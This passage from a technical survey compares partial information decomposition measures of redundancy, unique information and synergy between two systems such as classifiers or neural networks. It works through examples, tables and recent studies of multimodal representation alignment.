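Transforming the 90% system's labels can reproduce the 74% system exactly, so the deficiency in that direction is zero. In the other direction, no transformation does better than leaving the 74% system's labels unchanged, so the probability of a correct label remains 0.16 too low. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that uses the worse system therefore loses at most 0.16 on average in any decision about the concept. The average loss is exactly 0.16 when the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

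Banerjee and colleagues used deficiencies to construct measures of unique information. This requires measuring the deficiency in bits, and a standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the example, one deficiency is 0.116 bits and the other is 0. Subtracting each from the information in the corresponding system gives two candidates for redundancy, 0.531 − 0.116 = 0.415 bits and 0.173 − 0 = 0.173 bits. Since the decomposition allows only one redundancy, the construction takes the smaller. *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck* (2018) describes a general version that works for deficiencies and for other functions within certain bounds.

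*Partial Information Decomposition via Deficiency for Multivariate Gaussians* (Venkatesh and Schamberg, 2021) adapts the idea to Gaussian data with many dimensions. It considers only imitations that apply a linear transformation and add Gaussian noise, which makes the best one much easier to find. Engineers who study broadcasts to several receivers had already worked out when one Gaussian channel is a degraded version of another. Venkatesh and Schamberg show that degradation is the same relation as Blackwell's, so they could use the earlier results.

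### Other relatives of BROJA

Harder and colleagues proposed their measure, I_red, before BROJA. Each response of a system gives an observer a probability for each value of the target. I_red replaces the probabilities from one system's responses with the closest ones obtainable by averaging those from the other's, then measures how much information about the target remains. It does this in both directions and takes the smaller result as the redundancy. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that I_red and BROJA give zero redundancy in the same cases, and zero unique information in the same cases. The two measures are also equal for systems with identical channels, so I_red gives 0.531 bits for independent errors.

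The measures can differ in between. In one test, the sources are two dice and the target is the first die plus the second multiplied by a constant. Bertschinger and colleagues varied the correlation between the dice and found that the measures agreed when the constant was 1, 5 or 6, but that I_red was sometimes higher when it was 2, 3 or 4. They had no argument for which behaviour was more intuitive.

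The maximum-entropy variant, I_MES, starts from the same set of distributions as BROJA but selects the one with the highest entropy, which has no structure beyond what the two tables require. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) explains that the two sources are independent in this distribution once the target is known. The distribution therefore matches the independent-errors case exactly, without the invented correlation, and gives a redundancy of 0.320 bits, with 0.211 bits unique to each system. The same-errors case has the same tables, so its redundancy is also 0.320 bits, even though the errors are correlated. That is below the admissible range and makes the synergy −0.211 bits. Van Santen and colleagues use the same example to show that a formula by Lyu, Clark and Raviv, based on this distribution, can produce negative synergy.

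In *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition*, Artemy Kolchinsky defines redundancy as the most information about the target that any variable can carry while being a garbling of every source. An agent who sees only this variable can never do better than an agent who sees any one of the sources. *Partial information decomposition* (2024) describes this redundancy as the most information that could come through a channel produced by processing any one of the sources.

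Kolchinsky's measure matches BROJA in all four test cases, but the two differ on the earlier pair of classifiers, one with only false alarms and the other with only misses. BROJA gives a redundancy of about 0.12 bits. The best garbling of both classifiers is a system that labels two thirds of each kind of photograph correctly. It can be made from the first classifier by changing a third of its "animal" labels, or from the second by changing a third of its "no animal" labels. This system carries about 0.08 bits, which is Kolchinsky's redundancy. The two measures always agree on synergy, which is zero here. Because Kolchinsky's redundancy is smaller than BROJA's, his unique information is larger. His four parts add up to more than the pair carries because he rejects the inclusion-exclusion rule.

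The optimisation has the advantage of producing a description of the shared information as well as an amount. *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (Kolchinsky, 2026) extends this approach to Gaussian data with up to a thousand dimensions or sources. For a target with two dimensions, an ellipse can represent what each source reveals about it. The redundancy corresponds to the largest ellipse that fits inside all the sources' ellipses and still contains the circle representing no information.

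He tested the measure on a target with two independent features and two sources, each a noisy measurement of a different feature. He then added a third source, a noisy measurement of the features' sum. In his view, redundancy should be zero in both tests. He compared six measures that work for any number of sources and for Gaussian data, and only his own gave zero both times. MMI gave half a bit in both. This matters for concepts that researchers represent as vectors, because two networks may encode different directions of the same vector equally well.

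Liardi and colleagues also include a measure by Mages and colleagues based on *reachable decision regions*. It divides the target into yes-or-no questions, one for each value. For each question, a source's region is the set of all combinations of miss rate and false-alarm rate that an observer could achieve using that source. Although the measure is based on decisions, it gives 1 bit when the two systems encode different halves of the concept, the same as MMI. When the question is whether Y is (0, 1), an observer using either system can avoid all misses but will raise a false alarm for one of the other three values. The two systems therefore have identical regions for this question, and likewise for the other values. BROJA allows a wider class of decisions, including a bet on only one half of the concept, which is enough to distinguish the two systems.

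### Images, sound and text

Researchers have applied BROJA mainly to *multimodal* data, such as videos whose images, sound and words all bear on the same label. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, developed estimators for high-dimensional data and tested them on models trained with synthetic inputs. When only features common to both inputs determined the label, the estimates for a model that combined the inputs early were 0.47 for redundancy and 0.01 for each input's unique information. When only the first input's own features determined the label, the estimates were 0 for redundancy and 0.41 for the first input's unique information.

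In *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025) used terms from partial information decomposition to study when separately trained networks develop similar representations. They generated pairs of inputs with some features in common and others specific to one input. The label always depended on eight features, and they varied how many of these were specific to one input, from zero to eight. They trained a separate encoder on each input and compared the encoders with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how similarly two representations arrange the same examples.

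The highest alignment the encoders could reach fell as the number of specific features rose. When the label depended only on common features, better-aligned encoders performed better. With more specific features, the median correlation between alignment and performance dropped towards zero, and with more than three it was sometimes negative. The researchers found a similar contrast in real data, using a related score based on nearest neighbours. On AV-MNIST, which pairs images of digits with recordings of spoken digits, the correlations were 0.944 for the image encoders and 0.974 for the audio encoders. On MOSEI, a collection of opinion videos, all six correlations were negative, from −0.154 to −0.366.

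The study counted features instead of computing BROJA or any other redundancy measure for these data, and the two approaches can give different results. In one of the paper's small illustrations, each input contains one of two independent bits, and the label is 1 if either bit is 1. The paper counts two unique features and no redundant ones. But the two inputs have identical relations to the label, so BROJA gives no unique information, with 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that alignment depends on whether networks receive the same features, but weaker evidence about unique information in BROJA's sense.

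Fang, Zhang and Chan (2025), in *To Align or Not to Align*, did report estimates of the four parts. They also controlled alignment directly by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded similar representations of paired inputs, and varying its weight. In synthetic data where six or eight of the eight relevant features were common to both inputs, stronger alignment improved the encoders' accuracy at predicting the target until it levelled off. With none or two in common, accuracy fell steadily. With four, it peaked at a moderate weight of 0.4 to 0.6. The alignment scores rose with the weight at every level of redundancy, even where accuracy fell.

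For AV-MNIST, Fang and colleagues report a redundancy of 0.17, with 0.97 unique to the images, 0.03 unique to the audio and a synergy of 0.04. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the earlier study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, which described the dataset as highly redundant. The two studies may have used different versions of the data. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues used clean images and recordings, whereas the common version degrades the images and adds noise to the audio. The low total of the estimates also suggests that Fang and colleagues used degraded data. The four parts add up to 1.21, while the identity of one of ten equally common digits contains 3.32 bits (2.30 nats) of information, nearly all of which an accurate classifier of clean digits would capture.

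These estimates also describe the datasets, not the trained encoders. Either encoder may discard some of the information about the digit in the image or recording. Measuring what the two encoders share about the digit would require using their activations as the sources, which neither study did.

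## Shared information as something the two systems have in common

BROJA redundancy depends only on how each system relates to the concept, so it is the same whether two systems make the same mistakes or independent ones. On a third view, what two systems share also depends on how they relate to each other. Measures based on this view differ mainly in how exactly the systems must match.

### A variable that both systems can compute

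Péter Gács and János Körner proposed the strictest requirement in 1973. Their common variable W is the most informative variable that an observer can compute from either source alone:

K(X1;X2) = max H(W), where W = f(X1) = g(X2)

Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, illustrate this with two traffic cameras from different manufacturers. One labels a vehicle "car" where the other labels it "sedan" or "SUV". Software can translate both sets of labels into "light vehicle", and the translations always agree. W is the finest labelling for which this works. We can find it by drawing a line between any two responses, one from each system, that can occur together. Responses joined by a chain of lines must have the same value of W, and each separate group gets its own value. Any other variable that both systems can compute is a function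 of W, as *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) explains.

This is stricter than requiring both systems to recognise something, as an example adapted from *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (Banerjee and Griffith, 2015) shows. In the example, photographs show cats, dogs, birds or fish. The first system cannot distinguish cats from fish, and the second cannot distinguish cats from dogs. When a dog appears, both responses reveal that the animal is a mammal. But the second system's response is also compatible with a cat, and if the animal were a cat, the first system's response would not rule out a fish. "Mammal" is therefore not part of W, which only records whether the animal is a bird. Banerjee and Griffith connect this to common knowledge in game theory, where each person must know a fact, know that the other knows it, and so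 on.

*Intersection Information Based on Common Randomness* (Griffith, Chong and colleagues, 2013) used the idea to define redundancy as the information that W carries about the target. It was the first redundancy measure that never decreases when detail is added to the target. When two systems make the same errors, W is their label, so the redundancy is 0.531 bits. The redundancy is zero in the different-halves case, because the systems are independent and W is constant, and in the different-inputs case, because W records only which system answers.

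The redundancy is also zero when the errors are independent. All four combinations of labels occur, so any function that always gives the same result for both systems must be constant. By this measure, two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time and agree on 82% of photographs share nothing. The synergy is −0.320 bits, because a redundancy of zero lies below the admissible range.

Even a tiny amount of noise has this effect. *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable* (Griffith and Ho, 2014) gives an example in which one source always matches a yes-or-no target and the other is wrong on one input in a thousand. The second source carries 0.99 bits about the target and adds nothing to the first, so every non-negative measure gives a redundancy of 0.99 bits. The Gács–Körner measure gives zero, but would give 1 bit if the second source made no errors. Karakasis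 and Saad point out that the common information of two Gaussian variables is also zero unless they are perfectly correlated. A positive value is therefore strong evidence of sharing, but a value of zero from real activations is almost uninformative.

Banerjee and Griffith object more generally that no redundancy measure based on common information can give a non-negative decomposition when the sources are independent. This claim is too strong for the Gács–Körner measure with two sources. If the sources are independent, the measure gives zero redundancy and the co-information cannot be positive, so no atom is negative. The negative atoms appear when the sources are imperfectly related.

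### Looser versions of the common variable

Griffith and Ho's own remedy, I_alpha, is the most information about the target that a variable Q can carry without adding anything about the target to what either system carries. The systems need not both determine Q exactly. I_alpha gives the expected 0.99 bits in the noise example, but it fails in the earlier example in which one system distinguishes only birds and the other only dogs. The first system cannot separate cats from dogs, and the second cannot separate cats from birds, so Q must not help to separate either pair. Q then carries no information about the animal, and I_alpha gives zero redundancy and a synergy of −0.252 bits.

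The method of Kleinman and colleagues, as Karakasis and Saad describe it, requires only that both sources give the same probabilities for W. If the errors are independent, every pair of labels occurs, so W must still be constant. In practice, however, the method uses a neural network, and training penalizes differences between the two sets of probabilities but can still leave small ones.

I_RAV, an unpublished measure that J. Emenheiser contributed to the information theory software package *dit*, uses functions of both sources together. It extends co-information to a fourth variable, the output of such a function, and takes the highest value that any function gives. Van Santen and colleagues prove that this value is at least the minimum of the admissible range and at most BROJA's redundancy, so the measure produces no negative atoms.

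### Natural latents

Aaron Wyner proposed a different definition of common information in 1975. His W does not have to be a function of either source, but it must explain their association, meaning that the sources are independent given W. Wyner's common information is the least information about the pair that such a variable can carry. The mutual information between the sources is at least as large as Gács and Körner's common information and at most as large as Wyner's. For independent errors, the Gács–Körner value is 0, the mutual information is 0.320 bits and the Wyner value is 0.742 bits. In this case, the formula that Karakasis and Saad give for Wyner's best W describes a bit that matches each system's label 90% of the time, as the concept itself does.

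Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, combine the two requirements to study when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's. A latent variable is something an agent does not observe but uses to explain observations, such as the temperature of a gas. Two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observable parts of the environment but may explain them with different latents. Here the agents are the two systems, and the observables are parts of what both of them model. A latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

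- *Mediation*: given the latent, the observables are independent.
- *Redundancy*: an observer could compute the latent from either observable alone.

Redundancy here is a condition on a variable, not an amount in bits. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any reasonably large piece of the gas reveals the temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated pieces are independent given the temperature.

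The main theorem is that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines every latent that meets the redundancy condition. Given the mediating latent, the observables are independent, but the redundant latent is a function of each of them separately. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so the mediating latent leaves no uncertainty about the redundant one.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is therefore a function of any latent Bob uses to explain the association between the observables. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's. Bob could use either observable as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of each observable. If both agents' latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

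The theorem also tolerates some noise. The uncertainty left about the redundant latent is at most the error in the mediation condition plus twice the error in the redundancy condition. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities usually match. The error in the redundancy condition is 0.058 bits, so the coin's bias determines the first majority to within 0.12 bits. The Gács–Körner common information of the two batches is zero, because any number of heads in one batch can occur with any number in the other.

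This tolerance is limited. If the two systems' labels are the observables and the concept is both latents, the independent-errors case meets the mediation condition exactly. But each label leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the concept, so the theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty at 0.938 bits, only slightly below the concept's entropy of 1 bit. The bound is useful when each observable contains many noisy clues, as Carol's batches do.

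The theorem gives a reason to expect that some concepts will translate between a model and a person. It applies only if the two make the same predictions about the observables and each has a latent that fully accounts for the association between those observables. Researchers would need to establish both conditions for a trained network. The theorem does not identify which activation corresponds to which human word, a task that Wentworth and Lorell leave to the agents.

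### The smallest admissible redundancy

Another way to take the relation between the systems into account is to use the co-information of the real joint distribution. Van Santen and colleagues studied this option through Hi-Fi, a method that ranks the features of a dataset by how much they help to predict a target, alone and alongside other features. For two sources, its information-theoretic version is a decomposition at the bottom of the admissible range:

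redundancy = max(0, C), synergy = max(0, −C)

They define the *overlap* of a decomposition as the smaller of its redundancy and its synergy. Here the overlap is zero, because at least one of the two is always zero. No other non-negative decomposition has less redundancy, less synergy or more unique information.

Co-information separates a shared concept from shared mistakes by taking the association between the systems and subtracting the association that remains once an observer knows the concept. Two systems that make the same errors have 1 bit of association, of which 0.469 bits remain because their mistakes still match. The other 0.531 bits are redundancy. If their errors are independent, the systems have 0.320 bits of association, all of it due to the concept. If they never erred on the same photograph, the redundancy would drop to 0.262 bits.

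Unlike the Gács–Körner measure, the zero-overlap decomposition changes only slightly when the noise is slight. But it has the same weakness that Williams and Beer criticised in co-information, because equal amounts of redundancy and synergy cancel out.

### The same Shannon quantities but different sharing

Two distributions by Ryan James and James Crutchfield show how much this can matter. In the *dyadic* distribution, each pair of variables has its own bit in common. In the *triadic* distribution, all three variables have one bit in common, and each variable has a second bit that you can determine only if you know both of the others.

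For an illustration, let the concept record whether a speaker is an expert and whether the speaker is sincere, with all combinations equally common. The two distributions could then arise as follows:

| | First system encodes | Second system encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Dyadic | whether the speaker is an expert, and which of two languages the speaker uses | whether the speaker is sincere, and which of two languages the speaker uses |
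| Triadic | whether the speaker is an expert, and whether the speaker says yes or no | whether the speaker is an expert, and whether the speaker believes yes or no |

In the triadic case, a speaker is sincere when the statement matches the belief. Either system alone is enough to tell whether the speaker is an expert, but telling whether the speaker is sincere requires both. In the dyadic case, the systems encode different halves of the concept and share only the language, which is not part of the concept.

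Every Shannon quantity is the same in both cases. Each variable has 2 bits of entropy, any two have 3 bits together, and so do all three. Each system carries 1 bit about the concept, the pair carries 2, and the mutual information between the systems is 1 bit. Unlike the look-alike examples in the first section, these cases do not differ in that last quantity. Any formula that uses only Shannon quantities must therefore give the same answer for both. In each case, the zero-overlap redundancy is 0 bits, MMI is 1 bit, and Goodwell and Kumar's rescaled measure is 0.5 bits.

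Van Santen and colleagues propose a *pairwise-reference* decomposition that tells them apart. It starts from the three two-way tables: the first system with the concept, the second system with the concept, and the two systems with each other. Among all joint distributions with these tables, it selects the one with the highest entropy, which has no three-way structure beyond what the tables require. Let C₂ be the co-information of this substitute and T the difference between its entropy and that of the real distribution. Then C = C₂ − T, and the decomposition is:

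redundancy = max(0, C₂), synergy = T + max(0, −C₂)

In the triadic case, the two-way tables show no link between sincerity and either system. Sincerity is therefore random in the substitute, and only the speaker's expertise is still in common. C₂ and T are each 1 bit, so the decomposition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. In the dyadic case, the tables determine the whole distribution. C₂ and T are both zero, and each system has 1 bit of unique information.

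T is never negative, and on finite data its estimate is positive even if the true value is zero. A standard likelihood-ratio test can check whether it is larger than chance would produce. In simulations by Van Santen and colleagues, each with 2,000 observations, the test at the 5% significance level wrongly found three-way structure in 3.5% to 7% of runs and always detected real structure of about 0.01 bits or more. A positive T may still reflect the labelling process. If the concept is present only when two independent bits are both 1, T is zero, but flipping 10% of the labels at random raises it to 0.077 bits.

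### Adding constraints one at a time

The I_dep measure, which James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield offered as an alternative to BROJA, also uses the three two-way tables, but adds them one at a time. At each stage, it takes the distribution with the highest entropy that matches the tables so far. The question is how much the pair's information about Y rises when the table of X1 with Y is added. The answer depends on which tables are already in place, and the unique information of X1 is the smallest of the possible increases. The increases in two of the test cases, in bits, are these:

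| Tables already in place | Same errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| X1 with X2 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| X2 with Y | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| X1 with X2, and X2 with Y | 0 | 0.211 |

The two cases differ in the last row. If the systems are identical, the first system's relation to the concept follows from the second's relation to the concept and the relation between the two systems. The first system therefore has no unique information, and the redundancy is 0.531 bits. If their errors are independent, the first system has 0.211 bits of unique information and the redundancy is 0.320 bits.

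I_dep's result for the different-inputs case is more debatable. It gives 0.25 bits of redundancy, even though the photograph network and the drawing network never provide information about the same image. The smallest increase comes from a substitute that ignores how the two networks relate to each other, so both networks answer on a quarter of its inputs.

### One formula for five measures

Van Santen and colleagues show that the zero-overlap, pairwise-reference, I_dep, BROJA and MMI redundancies all have the same form:

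R = max over Q in a family of max(0, C_Q)

Q is a *reference distribution*, which matches the real one in certain respects, and C_Q is its co-information. The measures differ in what every member of the family must match:

| Measure | What the reference distributions keep |
|---|---|
| Zero-overlap | Everything, so the only member is the real distribution |
| Pairwise-reference | All three two-way tables |
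| I_dep | The same, plus one extra distribution in which the systems are independent given the concept |
| BROJA | The table of each system with the concept |
| MMI | Only the amount of information each system carries about the concept |

Each family contains the one above it in the table. The highest value in a larger family cannot be lower, so the redundancy can only stay the same or rise from one row to the next. These are the redundancies in bits for the four test cases, the two distributions of James and Crutchfield, and the concept that is present only when two independent bits are both 1:

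| Case | Zero-overlap | Pairwise-reference | I_dep | BROJA | MMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Independent errors | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Different halves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Different inputs | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both bits must be 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Dyadic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Triadic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

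The ordering shows what a researcher assumes by choosing a measure, but not that either end is better. Each redundancy is the co-information of the most redundant pair of systems in the family, or zero if that is negative. That pair's relevance depends on whether the claim is about the two real systems or about any two that match them in the respects listed.

The choice of measure often makes a large difference. In 800 random distributions, BROJA's median position was at the top of the admissible range when the variables had two values, and 63% of the way up when they had three. The median for I_dep was between 13% and 23% of the way up.

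With Gaussian variables and a one-dimensional target, there is no three-way structure, so the pairwise-reference and zero-overlap decompositions give the same values. In the earlier example, where the two systems have correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 with the target, the zero-overlap redundancy is zero when the correlation between the systems is below 0.14 or above 0.90. It peaks at 0.126 bits, the value under BROJA and MMI, when that correlation is about 0.67. I_dep gives the larger of 0.043 bits and the zero-overlap value.

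Zero overlap is harder to achieve when comparing more than two systems. Suppose network A encodes bits a and b, network B encodes a, and network C encodes c, while the concept consists of a and whether b and c differ. A shares one bit about the concept with B and has one bit of synergy with C. If a researcher merges B and C into one source, the two effects cancel and the zero-overlap redundancy is zero, even though adding C cannot remove the bit that A and B share. Van Santen and colleagues found that 21% to 79% of random three-source distributions, depending on how they generated them, had no non-negative decomposition with zero overlap on all the required pairs. With four sources, the range was 51% to 100%.

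### Three measures outside the ordering

The information-geometric measure, I_IG, uses two substitutes for the real distribution. In one, the target depends on the pair only through X1, and in the other only through X2. A continuous path of distributions connects the two, and the synergy is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and a point on the path. The resulting redundancy is about 0.42 bits for independent errors and zero for different halves and different inputs. Van Santen and colleagues find that I_IG can be higher or lower than BROJA. If the target is a pair of bits that agree 80% of the time, I_IG gives a redundancy of about 0.44 bits, whereas the identity property requires 0.278.

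The causal-tensor measure, I_CT, calculates how much information would remain if it had to pass from one system to the other and then to the target, and takes the smaller result of the two directions. Information passes between identical systems without loss, so their redundancy is 0.531 bits. With independent errors, the two systems' labels differ on 18% of inputs, and the step to the target adds another 10% chance of a flip. Only 0.198 bits remain, which is below the admissible range and makes the synergy negative.

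The interventional measure, I_do, is Lyu, Clark and Raviv's formula, mentioned in the previous section for its negative synergy. It replaces X1 with a stand-in that has the same relation to the target but no other connection to X2. The redundancy is the mutual information between the stand-in and X2. This isolates the association that the concept produces. When the errors are independent, I_do gives the same 0.320 bits as I_dep.

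The formula fails when a network is compared with its own copy. The stand-in makes independent errors, so the redundancy is again 0.320 bits. The formula counts the network's other 0.211 bits as unique, even though the copy gives the same response to every input. I_dep avoids this result by taking the larger of the formula's value and C₂, which is 0.531 bits for two identical networks.

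## Shared information as agreement on individual cases

The measures described so far average over inputs before comparing the two systems. Even I_min, which compares them separately for each value of the concept, averages over all the inputs with that value. A fourth approach measures what the two systems share on each input and then takes the average. It is based on the view that information is first of all a change of belief on one occasion.

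### Information on a single input

The change of belief on one input is the *pointwise mutual information*:

i(x;y) = log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]

Here x is the system's response and y is the true value of the concept. The result is positive if the response makes the true value more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. For the system that labels 90% of photographs correctly when half of them show animals, a correct label raises the probability of the true value from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives log₂ 1.8 = 0.848 bits. A wrong label lowers it to 0.1, which contributes −2.322 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits, which is the mutual information between the response and the concept.

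Conor Finn and Joseph Lizier, in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, explain the negative values with John Kelly's result about gambling. A gambler bets on each photograph at even odds and divides all her money between the outcomes according to their probabilities, so she puts 90% on the system's label. A correct label multiplies her money by 1.8, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.2. The logarithms of these factors are the two pointwise values. Finn and Lizier call negative values *misinformation*, meaning a loss on one occasion from a source that helps on average.

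### Common change in surprisal

Ince (2016), in *Measuring multivariate redundant information with pointwise common change in surprisal*, built a redundancy measure, I_ccs, from the co-information on each input:

c = i(x1;y) + i(x2;y) − i(x1,x2;y)

1. Replace the real distribution with the highest-entropy distribution that has the same three two-way tables. This is also the substitute in the pairwise-reference decomposition.
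2. For each combination of responses and target value, calculate the three pointwise terms and c.
3. Keep c if all four numbers have the same sign. Otherwise count zero.
4. Average the results.

The third step separates effects that ordinary co-information mixes. If both responses are informative but together provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone, c is negative, which indicates synergy. If one response is informative and the other is misinformative, Ince argues that there is no common change to measure.

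The earlier example with three equally common animals shows the rule at work. The first system distinguishes only birds and the second only dogs. The substitute is the same as the real distribution here, and the values in bits are these:

| Animal | First system | Second system | Pair | c | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.585 | 0.585 | 1.585 | −0.415 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
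| Bird | 1.585 | 0.585 | 1.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Average | 0.918 | 0.918 | 1.585 | 0.252 | 0.390 |

When the animal is a dog, the first system rules out a bird and the second rules out both a bird and a cat, so they share the 0.585 bits from excluding the bird. When the animal is a cat, each system rules out a different alternative, so I_ccs counts no shared information. BROJA's redundancy is 0.252 bits because it is a co-information, which subtracts the synergy on cats from the redundancy on dogs and birds.

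### Specificity and ambiguity

Finn and Lizier object that pointwise co-information can be negative and that no inequality justifies treating it as an overlap. They also dislike setting the awkward cases to zero. Their measure, I_PM (also written I±), first splits each pointwise value into two parts that are never negative:

i(x;y) = log₂ 1/p(x) − log₂ 1/p(x|y)

The first part, the *specificity*, is large when the response is rare, because a rare response rules out more possibilities. The second, the *ambiguity*, is large when the response is unlikely given the truth. For the 90% system, each label occurs half the time, so the specificity is always 1 bit. The ambiguity is 0.152 bits when the label is right and 3.322 bits when it is wrong.

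On each input, I_PM is the smaller of the two systems' specificities minus the smaller of their ambiguities. The redundancy is the average of this difference over inputs. Unlike the other measures so far, I_PM satisfies the target chain rule, so redundancy about a two-part target adds up consistently over its parts.

### Shared exclusions

Taking a minimum makes a formula hard to use in training a neural network, because the formula has no derivative where the smaller value switches from one source to the other. Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020), in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*, avoid this with a statement that contains the word "or". Suppose an observer learns only that the first system gave response x1 or the second gave response x2 (or both), without learning which. Anyone who sees either response can confirm the statement, so whatever it reveals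 about the concept is available from each system. Their measure is the average information in such statements:

I_sx = average of log₂ [p(y | X1 = x1 or X2 = x2) / p(y)]

For example, two systems with independent errors both label a photograph "animal". The statement is then "at least one of the systems said 'animal'". It is true of 59% of all photographs, and 83.9% of those show animals. If this photograph does show one, the shared information is log₂ (0.839/0.5) = 0.747 bits. The letters "sx" stand for *shared exclusion*, because the statement excludes only the photographs that both responses exclude, here those that both systems label "no animal".

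These are the redundancies for the four test cases, in bits:

| Case | I_ccs | I_PM | I_sx | Admissible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same errors | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 only |
| Independent errors | 0.578 | 0.816 | 0.588 | 0.320 to 0.531 |
| Different halves | 0 | 1 | 0.415 | 0 to 1 |
| Different inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |

The measures differ most when the two responses reveal different halves of the value. I_PM is 1 bit because it compares only how much probability each response rules out. The "or" statement rules out only one of the four values, the one that is wrong in both halves, so I_sx is log₂ (4/3) = 0.415 bits.

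### Two networks that answer on different inputs

The different-inputs case is the best argument for the pointwise view. On a photograph of an animal, the photograph network raises the probability of "animal" from 0.5 to 1, which provides 1 bit of information. The drawing network gives no answer and leaves the probability at 0.5. Together they provide 1 bit, so the co-information is zero on this input and, by symmetry, on every other. I_PM is zero because the smaller specificity and the smaller ambiguity are both 1 bit. I_sx is zero because the statement "the photograph network output 'animal' or the drawing network gave no answer" is true of every photograph, and half of the photographs show animals.

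All three measures therefore give each network 0.5 bits of unique information, with no redundancy and no synergy. BROJA and MMI instead give 0.5 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Finn and Lizier consider zero redundancy the only justifiable answer, because the two networks never inform an observer about the same image. They attribute BROJA's 0.5 bits of redundancy to the assumption that redundancy depends only on how each system relates to the target.

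Ince challenges the same assumption by starting from the idea behind BROJA, that unique information should give its owner an advantage. BROJA tests for this advantage by having two agents make decisions separately and comparing their rewards. Ince argues that the agents should also be able to play against each other, with one of them setting the stakes. They move at the same time under the same reward rule, and neither learns what the other has seen.

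His example uses a different distribution, but the game also works for the two networks. Each player says whether an image shows an animal and wins the stake if correct. The player with the photograph network sets the stake at 2 points when the network gives an answer and 1 point when it does not. On photographs she always wins 2 points, while her opponent has to guess and wins 1 on average. On drawings she wins half a point on average and her opponent wins 1. Over all images she averages 1.25 points and her opponent 1. If the opponent had a copy of the photograph network instead, no choice of stakes would give her an advantage.

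A defender of BROJA can reply that the game has changed the target. The stake depends on whether the image is a photograph, so the players' rewards depend on the type of image as well as the animal. When the target records both, BROJA already gives each network 0.5 bits of unique information. The choice between the measures therefore depends on the claim. Zero shared information is the right answer if the claim is that the two networks recognise animals in the same images, but BROJA's half bit is defensible if the claim is that either network would serve equally well on a mixed stream of images.

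### More shared information than either system has

The independent-errors case causes trouble for all three measures. Each system carries 0.531 bits about the concept, yet the redundancy is between 0.578 and 0.816 bits. The unique information of each system is therefore negative: −0.047 bits for I_ccs, −0.285 for I_PM and −0.057 for I_sx. The contributions of individual photographs show how this happens:

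| Labels | Share of photographs | I_ccs | I_PM | I_sx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.747 |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 0 | 0.848 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 1% | 0 | −2.322 | −1.635 |
| Average | | 0.578 | 0.816 | 0.588 |

The 0.531 bits that each system provides on its own include a large penalty for the 10% of photographs it gets wrong. Most of these errors are made by only one of the systems, so they barely reduce the redundancy. I_ccs also excludes the photographs that both systems get wrong, because two wrong labels together mislead an observer by more than the sum of their separate effects. Ince classes this as synergistic misinformation.

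I_PM also has a problem in the second row, where the systems give opposite answers but I_PM is as high as when both are right. It equals the specificity, which is 1 bit for either label, minus the ambiguity of the correct label only. I_PM is therefore a poor measure of agreement on individual inputs, even though it is computed input by input.

All three measures also find higher redundancy when the systems' errors are independent than when they are identical. Redundancy measured by I_PM is 0.531 bits when the systems always err together, 0.816 bits when their errors are independent, and 0.848 bits when they never err on the same photograph. By these measures, a network therefore shares more information with a network that makes different mistakes than with an exact copy of itself.

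The effect does not require an unusual distribution. Van Santen and colleagues found at least one negative atom in 26% to 97% of their 800 random distributions, depending on the measure and how they generated the distributions.

### What a negative atom means

Defenders of these measures accept the negative values. Ince gives an example in which one system is always right and carries 1 bit. The other labels every animal correctly but also labels a fifth of the remaining photographs "animal", and it carries 0.61 bits. I_ccs assigns the two systems 0.77 bits of redundancy, which leaves the second with −0.16 bits of unique information, exactly the contribution of its false alarms. He argues that the second system adds only misinformation to the first, so a negative number describes its contribution correctly. Mutual information is never negative because its positive terms outweigh its negative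 ones over all inputs, but this need not hold for each part of a decomposition.

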